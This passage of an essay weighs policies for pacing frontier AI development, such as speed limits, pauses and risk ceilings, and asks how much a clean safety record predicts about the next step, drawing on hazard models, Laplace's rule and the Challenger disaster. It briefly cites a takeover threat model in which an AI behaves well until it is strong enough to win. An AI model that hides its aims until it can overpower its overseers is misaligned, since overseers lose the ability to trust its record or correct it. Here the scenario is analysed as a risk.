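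Perplexity also misses much of the progress in AI. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that their perplexity scores differ very little. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from further training after a model had learned to predict text. Under a speed limit based on perplexity, the company would have appeared to make almost no progress.

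Regulators could test what models can do instead, but such tests are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes estimates by METR, a research group that rates models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human programmer. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice its figure for the best model of two months earlier, but with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. So the length of task that the best models could handle might have stayed the same over those two months or grown elevenfold. Measuring the rate of progress means comparing two measurements, so regulators need more precise tests to limit that rate than to cap capability at a fixed level.

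The nine-month lag and Amodei's waiting period partly avoid this problem, because a regulator can enforce them by checking dates. Someone still has to decide which models are new enough or capable enough to count, and whether a given task is AI research. The risk ceiling is the hardest to enforce, because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe.

### When a slow climb is safer

Suppose a regulator could set the speed exactly. Whether a lower speed would be safer depends on the kind of danger. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an accounting that he credits to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. For a climb at a steady speed through similar levels, it comes to

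total hazard = (state hazard per month × months) + (step hazard per level × levels).

A slower climb takes more months to cover the same levels, so it raises the risk from state hazard and leaves the risk from step hazard unchanged. If nothing else changes, going slowly makes the climb more dangerous.

That can reverse if safety research makes every level less dangerous over time, or if a step is more dangerous when taken quickly. The table shows both cases with invented numbers. There are ten levels to climb, each level adds 0.01 to the total hazard, and each month adds 0.001. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard.

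| Assumption | One month per level | Three months per level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| Safety research halves both hazards every year | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| A step at one-third the speed has one-third the hazard | 10.4% | 6.1% |

The slow climb is better only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough, which in this example means halving it at least every 39 months or so. If halving takes longer than that, the climber should hurry.

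Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss the possibility that danger rises more than proportionally with speed, as in the last row. This is plausible for AI, because a developer in a hurry may start on the next model before anyone has examined the last one, and may let a flawed model help design its successor. Amodei's sixty-day waiting period makes sense mainly on this assumption, since sixty days is long enough to examine a model before putting it to work but too short for much new safety research. Delayed catastrophes, as in Liski and Salanié's model, are another reason to space out the steps.

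### A limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator who sets a speed limit also has to deal with a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem with a model in which a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Wider use or further development increases society's gains from a good technology and its losses from a bad one. Nobody can later reduce the level of use or development. The company learns by raising that level and also as time passes, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator.

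The regulator can use taxes, fixed caps or any other charge that depends on the path the company takes. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the company may learn and however little it cares about harm. They prove that an adaptive speed limit does this. At each date, the regulator works out how high it would go if it ran the company itself with the information it has. It sets the cap at that height, and the company may do as it likes below it. The cap for the next date depends on what the regulator learns in the meantime.

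Suppose each level brings society 1 a year in benefit if the technology is good and does 5 a year in harm if it is bad. Society should climb only if the chance that the technology is good is above 83%. A company that gets the full benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm will climb at any chance above 50%. The regulator thinks the chance is 90% and would go to level 2 this year, so it sets the cap there.

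If the company's tests lower the chance to 40%, it will stop voluntarily, and society is better off than under the regulator's plan. If they lower it only to 70%, the company will go to level 2 even though society would have wanted it to stop. But the regulator's 90% is an average over everything the company might find out, including such results. On average, society therefore does at least as well as if the company had known nothing extra and the regulator had made every decision. No rule can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing extra.

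In the full model, a company may also hold back to wait for news. Most of the proof goes toward showing that society gains from this too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to change halfway, at least when the number of levels is finite. Adding a reward for climbing right up to the limit would give an equally good guarantee at the start. But once the climb was under way, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward, because it discourages the company from stopping early when it gets bad news. A company that foresaw this would not trust the promise of a reward.

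The theorem supports a limit that responds to evidence over one that a legislature fixes in advance, but it doesn't show that pacing is better than halting. If the regulator would itself hold the level steady until more information arrived, the adaptive limit is a pause. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see what level the company has reached, which is the weak point of every pacing proposal. And in the model, a bad technology does steady harm for as long as people use it, whereas a catastrophe would end the whole process at once.

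### Gan's model of pacing

Gan's paper brings catastrophe back into the analysis and examines how much a given delay would improve safety. He compares the problem to a mountain expedition with a safety rule and a weather window. The safety rule represents a ceiling on risk, and the weather window represents the time the leading developer has before a rival catches up.

The developer in the model has a growing supply of computing power, which it divides among paying customers, research that raises capability, and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. At any moment its hazard rate is

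[h + (k × speed)] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current system, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k depend on how capable the system is. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current system and of every later one.

Nobody knows the productivity of safety research, Gan's term for how fast research adds to S. He therefore asks how low that productivity could be before a regulator could no longer promise to keep both the ceiling and the deadline, rather than looking for the policy that works best on a single guess.

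Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example and are based on judgment. The forecasters supposed that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. They put the chance of catastrophe over those months at 75%, and thought a good risk ceiling could lower it to about 40%. They also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, and infers that each month of such research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He uses that figure as his central guess about the research's productivity, but its accuracy depends on the forecasters' intuition.

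At full speed in this scenario, the hazard rate rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end. One month at that final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, because more capable systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan sets the ceiling at a combined hazard rate of about 4.9% a month for three companies.

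Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard about 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power goes to safety and productivity matches the central guess, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus a year of delay. If productivity is below 57% of the central guess, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can satisfy both promises.

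Gan then looks for a policy that can keep both promises. The developer holds capability constant for a year and uses all its computing power for safety research, then raises capability at the original full speed, one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so raising capability takes only an eighth of the supply instead of half, and the developer uses the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69% of the central guess. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for raising capability at full speed without the pause and with productivity at the central guess.

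Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, even though they get nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because computing power grows so fast in the model that most of the five-year value comes near the end. Over two years the loss is 100%, and it is hard to see how a company could survive that without a government paying its bills.

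If the regulator is sure that productivity is no lower than the central guess, a milder version is enough. The developer spends seven and a half months only on safety research, then gives 40% of its computing power to safety during the climb. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but they still lose about half of the value over the first two. Better evidence about productivity can therefore greatly reduce the value lost in achieving the same level of safety.

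The ceiling provides less protection than these results suggest. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would face a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under Gan's policy is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the climb.

Many people would also reject the 75% figure. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower figure doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. It matters more whether knowledge gained from early systems still protects people from later ones. If half of it becomes useless as capability rises, the year of learning is no longer enough, even at the central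 guess.

### When to slow down

Gan's policy is a pause followed by a full-speed climb. The AI Futures Project would rather do most of the slowing down near the end. Its forecasters complain that reserving fixed shares of computing power slows progress mainly at low levels of capability, when delay is least useful. Delay is more useful later, because mistakes are more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with the safety research. Bostrom makes much the same argument for postponing a slowdown until researchers have the actual system to study.

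In Gan's model, an extra month of safety research is worth having if

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still.

Early on, nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current system is fairly safe, so a month's pause is well worth it. Late in the 18 months, pausing means spending longer with a dangerous system. With ordinary safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile after about 16 months.

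A year-long pause at the very start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the climb and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is a little after nine months. Even then, waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%. Either change alone makes almost no difference. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

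The forecasters could answer that more capable AI will make safety research far more than three times as productive. That is possible, but nobody has measured it, and a developer who waits for better AI research assistants may have to trust them with its own safety.

### Pausing while computing power grows

Gan finds that a 12-month pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing, provided the pause begins early enough. In his scenario, pausing immediately cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even though the pause adds state hazard. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the risk.

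The benefit of a pause comes from advancing faster afterward. The supply of computing power quadruples during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level. An early pause adds little risk because the developer is waiting at a fairly safe level, while a late pause adds more because it means a year with a system that is already dangerous. If computing power didn't grow, an idle pause would be harmful whenever it happened.

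Belrose warns that capability would jump when a pause ended, and the AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder". In Gan's model, this jump makes an idle pause helpful because he assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest they might be, the rush after the pause could add more risk than it removes. Defending an idle pause with this result therefore also requires arguing that the rush is harmless.

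Spreading the delay evenly avoids the rush, but it doesn't help if research achieves nothing. In the same scenario, reserving computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Making companies use old models for research raises it by about 17 points, because that rule slows the climb most near the top, where each month is most dangerous.

If a regulator is wrong about productivity, fixed shares of computing power will therefore keep the climb on schedule but may make it more dangerous than anyone expected, while a risk ceiling will limit the danger but may lengthen the delay. Gan's ceiling delays the climb by 25 months if productivity is half the central guess, and by 52 months if it is a quarter. In either case, a rival that needs a year to catch up would overtake the developer long before the delay ended.

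### Objections from people who want a halt

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He accused his own company and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Slowing down does not improve a gamble if the odds stay the same. Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to outlaw superintelligence, responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that people must ban AI that is too powerful for them to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

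Amodei rejects the comparison with dice. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

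In Gan's terms, MIRI's leaders and Amodei disagree about how productive safety research is. MIRI's leaders think we can learn little from present methods about controlling a superintelligence, which would put productivity near zero. If nobody can rule that out, no regulator can guarantee both a tight ceiling and a deadline, however it schedules the work. Amodei thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive. He may be right, but he doesn't give the figure a regulator would need.

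People who want a halt can also object that the ceiling on risk is too lax. If it were a thousand times stricter, at about 0.005% a month, it would still be very lax compared with the rules for aircraft, but safety research would have to halve the danger about ten more times. By Gan's formula, this would take at least 46 months at the central guess, well beyond the 30 that the deadline allows, and the system at the start of the climb would already exceed the ceiling. Whether to slow down or halt therefore depends heavily on how much risk people will accept, and a strict enough ceiling leads to a halt.

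The deadline matters just as much. To meet the same requirement, productivity has to be at least 57% of the central guess with a one-year delay, but only 12% with a ten-year delay. The AI Futures Project expects that only an international agreement could make a delay that long possible, because otherwise a rival would overtake the country that waited. If rivals kept such an agreement, Amodei's case against a long pause would be much weaker, since it rests partly on the fear that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first.

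### Objections from people who want no limit

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks leading companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

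The AI Futures Project partly agrees about the officials. Its forecasters warn that a government could use a risk ceiling to punish a company it disliked, because the risk estimates depend on judgment. The ceiling aims most directly at the danger, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse. Cheating is easier to spot with fixed shares of computing power, which apply equally to every company.

Pachocki considers defense the best argument for speed. Criminals and rogue AI systems will attack computer networks and might help create dangerous germs, and people will need powerful AI to stop them. This is a state hazard that more capable AI could reduce, so slowing down has a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. Pachocki still thinks it would be wrong to use defense as an excuse for recklessness. A developer could also use its best existing models for defense while it delays the next one, as Anthropic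 does when it exempts safety work from its 14-day wait.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) deny that safer development has to be slower. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later if the need becomes clear. Their plan is close to what the employees asked for in July. It works if the need becomes clear in time, which supporters of an early halt doubt.

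Delay also leads to deaths, which Gan's 4.1% and 13% leave out because they cover only lost services. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 39 million people, or roughly 0.5% of everyone alive, would die during the seven-and-a-half-month delay in Gan's milder policy. Even if advanced AI could have saved all of them, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. In Gan's scenario it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 67 points. If the risk at full speed were only 5%, the same policy would still lower it by more than 4 points. But if safety research is nearly useless, those people would die and the risk would barely fall.

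## Whether a safe record predicts a safe next step

Anyone choosing between climbing, pausing and slowing down needs to estimate the risk of the next step. The most obvious evidence is that no earlier step led to a catastrophe. How strongly this record suggests that the next step is safe depends on what the climber was unsure about when she started. The simplest case is one where every step carries the same risk.

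### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 300 times and nobody has died. If the true death rate were 1%, the chance of 300 survivals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The record therefore makes a death rate well above 1% hard to believe, but not one slightly below it. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at that rate n successes in a row would have only a 5% chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because it has not yet led to a disaster.

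The bystander to Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder should accept a hazard rate of at most about 1 in 8,000. Bringing the upper bound on that rate down so far would take about 24,000 trials without a failure. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a rate as high as about one in four.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that people who use the upper bound on risk as a best guess are too pessimistic, and that their pessimism compounds when they multiply several such figures together. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death probably has a death rate well below 1%, but she can't show this from her record alone.

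The rule also depends on where the count begins. A reader of Cook's (2010) *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* asked about a proofreader who finds an error on the first page and then none on the next 300. Counting only the 300 clean pages gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, while counting all 301 gives about 1.6%. Restarting the count after a failure is fair if somebody has fixed the cause. Otherwise, anyone could get a clean record by starting the count just after the last failure.

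### What testing can establish

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

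They then ask how an engineer could know that a piece of software meets the requirement. Suppose she starts with no opinion about its failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t/(t + s).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An engineer who wanted an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would have to test it for a billion hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. She could test much less if she were already confident in the software, but then most of her confidence would come from what she believed beforehand. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million-hour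 figure before she begins.

Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on. In tests of one command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to start by finding the faults that cause frequent trouble, and the ones that remain may hardly ever cause an error. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

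The software may still be safe, because people can build things that are far safer than they can prove in advance. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that nobody could fully verify the software. Someone who wants proof before taking a step is often asking for more evidence than anyone could collect.

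In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after almost two decades and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then became whether the simulation was accurate. They also complained that other writers had misread them as claiming a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and engineers can raise it by designing systems that are easier to check.

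### Laplace's rule in the climbing game

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how quickly confidence should grow with each success. Suppose a climber has the same chance of failing on every step, doesn't know what it is, and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of one safe step is 1/2, the chance of two in a row is 1/3, and the chance of k in a row is 1/(k + 1). So after k safe steps, the chance that the next is also safe is 1/(k + 2) divided by 1/(k + 1), and the chance that it fails is

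1/(k + 2).

Now put this climber in the climbing game, where each level is worth 1 point and failure costs her all her points plus a penalty of L. After k safe steps, she has k points. The next step gains her 1 point with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) and loses her k + L points with probability 1/(k + 2). On average, it changes her score by

[(k + 1) − (k + L)]/(k + 2) = (1 − L)/(k + 2).

The k cancels in the numerator, so she should go on exactly when L is below 1, however many safe steps she has taken. Each success makes her more confident but also gives her one more point to lose, and these two effects cancel out.

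| Safe steps so far | Chance that the next fails | Average change in score if L = 0.5 | Average change in score if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.25 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.10 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 10% | +0.05 | −0.3 |
| 98 | 1% | +0.005 | −0.03 |

If L is 4, even 98 safe steps don't make the next one worth taking. Planning more steps ahead doesn't help, because planning to climb from level k to any higher level n changes her expected score by (n − k)(1 − L)/(n + 1), which is negative whenever L is above 1.

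If L is below 1, the bold climber should always take one more step, but her chance of reaching level n is only 1/(n + 1), and if she never stops, she is certain to fall eventually. With no extra penalty, a plan to stop at level 99 has an expected score of 0.99, from a 1% chance of 99 points and a 99% chance of nothing. Deciding on each step separately can therefore lead to a climb that hardly anyone survives.

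Suppose Laplace's climber first takes m practice steps on the ground, where the chance of slipping is the same but a slip does no harm. If all of them are safe, she should go on exactly when the penalty L is below m + 1. With a penalty of 4, four practice steps are enough. With a penalty of a million, she needs about a million. Safe trials at low stakes can therefore justify a climb, but safe steps on the climb itself cannot, provided that the chance of slipping really is the same on the ground as on the mountain.

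Her confidence grows much faster if she thinks she may be unable to slip. Suppose she gives that a 50% chance and otherwise knows nothing about her failure rate. After k safe steps, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(k + 2)², which after 98 steps is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. About a thousand practice steps would be enough to justify the first real step against a penalty of a million. Littlewood and Strigini similarly distinguish evidence that software may have no faults, such as good engineering practice, from evidence that it has a particular low failure rate.

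Laplace knew that counting past events was a poor substitute for understanding their cause. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood why it rises.

### The chicken and the turkey

So far we have assumed that every step carries the same unknown risk. But the risk may change as a climber goes higher, so her safe record at lower heights may not predict whether the next step is safe.

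Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, published twelve years before he wrote about Icarus, describes a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who feeds it. One day the man wrings its neck instead. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, retold the story with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007). A farmer feeds the turkey for 1,000 days, and each meal makes it more confident that people are its friends, so it is most confident just before Thanksgiving, when it is in the most danger.

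Laplace's rule gives the turkey about a 0.1% chance of disaster on day 1,001. The arithmetic is right, but the rule assumes that each day is another draw from the same process. The farmer feeds the turkey because he means to eat it, so the meals and the slaughter have the same cause. His reason for feeding the turkey is therefore better evidence of what will happen to it than the number of meals.

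The turkey story is a limited argument for caution, because many records stay reliable and nobody tells stories about those. The turkey could also have made a better prediction by induction if it had known what happened to earlier turkeys, but humanity has no earlier civilization that built superintelligence to learn from. The story shows only that a clean record can mislead, so anyone who thinks a particular record is misleading has to say what plays the part of the farmer. MIRI's answer is an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, in which case its good behavior, like the turkey's meals, would not show that the next step is safe.

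A second difficulty arises even without a farmer, because the climber has to decide what to count. Suppose each generation of AI uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, and five generations have been safe. If she counts generations, Laplace's rule gives the sixth a 14% chance of disaster. If she instead uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with computing power in place of hours, a tenfold increase has about a 90% chance of disaster, no matter how many safe increases came before. She claims to know nothing in advance in both cases, but gets very different answers. So neither number deserves much trust without some reason to think that danger depends on the number of generations or on computing power.

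### When a record is a good guide

Builders do learn about new heights from earlier ones. An engineer who adds weight to a steel beam a little at a time can watch it bend. At first it bends in proportion to the load, and then it starts to bend more than that, so she knows to stop well before it breaks. A glass shelf may break without warning, however small the steps are. The beam's record is informative because the steps are small, the hazard changes smoothly from one load to the next, and signs of failure appear early.

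A smoothness assumption limits how much the hazard can rise from one level to the next. Suppose we know that it can at most double. If 300 clean trials at the present level put the upper bound there at 1%, the bound for the next level is 2%. Lowering the next level's bound to 1 in 8,000 would take 48,000 clean trials at the present one. If the hazard could jump by any amount, no number of trials at the present level would give a bound for the next. AI developers can run enormous numbers of trials on an existing system, but they have few reasons to believe that the hazard rises smoothly.

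Each of the three conditions can fail in complicated machines. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a long series of small improvements, each run long enough to show that it is reliable, could turn an ordinary product into an extremely dependable one. But strengthening one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain onto another part that cannot bear it. The problem is worse in software, because software usually fails when particular circumstances combine, and there is often no load an engineer could raise slowly while watching for trouble. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are, so it is also hard to tell whether a new one is a small change from the last.

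In some fields, small failures usually precede large ones. According to *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, serious harm to patients usually follows smaller failures such as missed cues and delayed decisions. A hospital with no deaths and few small failures therefore has better evidence of safety than one known only to have had no deaths. Where the first failure may be catastrophic, the absence of small failures is not evidence of safety.

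### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers also distrust a clean record because nobody would be around to see a disastrous one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) consider asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose likelihood scientists estimate from how often they have happened. But a disaster that killed all observers, or prevented them from evolving, can't appear in anyone's history. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people systematically underestimate how often such disasters occur.

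Here is an example with invented numbers. An asteroid may strike a planet during a given period, and a strike has a 90% chance of leaving no observers. Any survivors find a crater. The table shows what happens to 1,000 planets in a safe universe and 1,000 in a dangerous one.

| | Safe universe: strikes hit 10% of planets | Dangerous universe: strikes hit 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that still have observers | 910 | 550 |
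| Planets with observers and no crater | 900 | 500 |

In the dangerous universe, half of all planets suffer a strike, but only 50 of the 550 with observers have a crater. An astronomer who took the share of observed planets with craters as the risk of a strike would put it at 9% instead of 50%. She also learns very little about which universe she is in from finding no crater, because 99% of observers in the safe one find none, and so do 91% in the dangerous one. If she first thought the two universes equally likely, she should now give the safe one only a 52% chance.

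Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that there are disasters we could never discover in our own past, but denies that this biases our estimates of risk. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* also lists an earlier rebuttal by Toby Crisford. The basic reply is that the astronomer has left out the evidence of her own existence, which is more likely in the safe universe and so cancels out the shadow. The safe universe has 900 planets with observers and no crater, and the dangerous one has 500, so the chance that she is in the safe universe is 64%. Someone watching her planet from a safe distance would reach the same figure on seeing that no asteroid struck.

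The disagreement is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. It matters less for AI than for asteroids. The asteroid strikes in question happened, or didn't, before anyone existed to hold an opinion about them. With AI, people were here before each step and could say in advance how likely they were to survive it on each view. If they survive, they learn which view made the better prediction and can revise their beliefs in the ordinary way. All the calculations in the climbing game use this method. A climber is right to be encouraged by her record of not falling, as far as Laplace's assumptions apply to her, even though she could not have had a record of falling.

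If someone still suspects an anthropic shadow, she can look at smaller disasters. An asteroid that destroys a region leaves people elsewhere to study the crater, so the record of medium-sized strikes is much less distorted. This works only if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones.

### The Challenger launches

Vice recounts that the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, urged NASA to postpone because of the freezing weather. Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

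All 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident returned safely. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12%, and Laplace's rule gives the next flight a 1 in 26 chance of disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. Supporting that rate from the flight record alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

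Feynman also looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rockets of all kinds, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that great care might lower the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The turkey could have used the same kind of evidence by looking at what had happened to other turkeys. Feynman's estimate was roughly right. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

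The record was also much less clean than it looked. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the boosters, and on seven of the 24 flights hot gas had damaged O-rings in the kind of joint that later failed. The design allowed for no damage. Some officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned only a third of the way through one ring. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. He also wrote that when someone plays Russian roulette, surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next."

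In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA managers were following the rules when they accepted damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. When engineers first found a damaged ring, they investigated, concluded that the joint would still seal, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. After that, they expected damage of that kind, and only worse damage needed a new explanation. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Each safe flight slightly raised the amount of damage considered normal, and nobody ever had to decide to exceed the original limit.

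On her account, the failure was harder to prevent than recklessness would have been. Any organization that operates complicated machines sees anomalies all the time and can't stop for each one, and the one that mattered becomes obvious only in hindsight. Still, when a seal burns that was designed not to, that is evidence that the engineers misunderstand the seal, even if the flight lands safely.

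The launch was also far outside the range of temperatures NASA had tried. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and this one took place just above freezing, after a night well below it. The engineers had some evidence that cold made the rubber slow to seal. But people considered only the flights with damaged rings, and they saw no clear pattern because damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F. The commission later looked at all the flights. The four with the coldest joints, at 63°F or below, had all suffered damage, while only three of the twenty or so warmer ones had. Used properly, the record would have shown that the hazard rose as the temperature fell.

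### How people read near misses

Counting only launches and losses would score all 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster as successes. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* warns that this method can make a program with many narrow escapes look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure.

A near miss can raise or lower the estimated risk of the next mission, depending on what is uncertain. Suppose a system is either robust, with a 1% chance of trouble on each mission, or fragile, with a 20% chance, and both are equally likely. When trouble comes, luck prevents a disaster half the time. The chance of disaster on the first mission is about 5%. An uneventful mission lowers the estimate for the next one slightly, to 4.7%. A near miss raises it to about 9.5%, because trouble is 20 times as likely in a fragile system. If the frequency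 of trouble were known and only the strength of the defenses were uncertain, a near miss would lower the estimate, because it would be evidence that the defenses work. Someone who counts every near miss as a success is assuming that only the defenses are in doubt.

People tend to count near misses as successes. In the first experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants judged a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which chance saved the mission. Both groups of participants, students and NASA employees or contractors, rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one. They rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both. So participants judged the managers mostly by the outcome, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

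In a second set of experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley tested whether this was because they had rationally lowered their estimate of the danger, and found that this explanation didn't fit well. People felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable, so giving them a better estimate of the probability may do little to change what they choose.

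*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about past near misses can make people less inclined to protect themselves from hurricanes. According to Newswise, both risk experts and members of the general public chose less insurance and were less willing to evacuate when they had this information.

What people hear about a near miss strongly affects whether they take precautions. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared people who learned of a harmless near miss, people who learned of one that did visible damage, and people who learned of none. The first group was the least likely to take precautions. Its members were more optimistic than the others, though their general appetite for risk was the same. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the harmless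 kind a "resilient" near miss, because it seems to show that the system can withstand a blow. A "vulnerable" near miss, which people remember as a disaster that almost happened, makes them more careful, though the danger may have been the same in both cases.

In most of these experiments, people imagine a decision, and real behavior is less consistent. Dillon cites a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which then missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. Findings on farmers are also mixed. According to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a close call made farmers more cautious in some studies and made them overestimate their control in others. The experiments are good evidence that people can misread a lucky escape, but weaker evidence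 of how often they do.

People can't learn from near misses that go unreported. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied two decades of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that people at NASA were less likely to report near misses when the agency emphasized safety less, and more likely to when it put safety ahead of other goals. So when an organization becomes more dangerous, its record can look cleaner because people report fewer near misses.

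## What the record of AI systems shows so far

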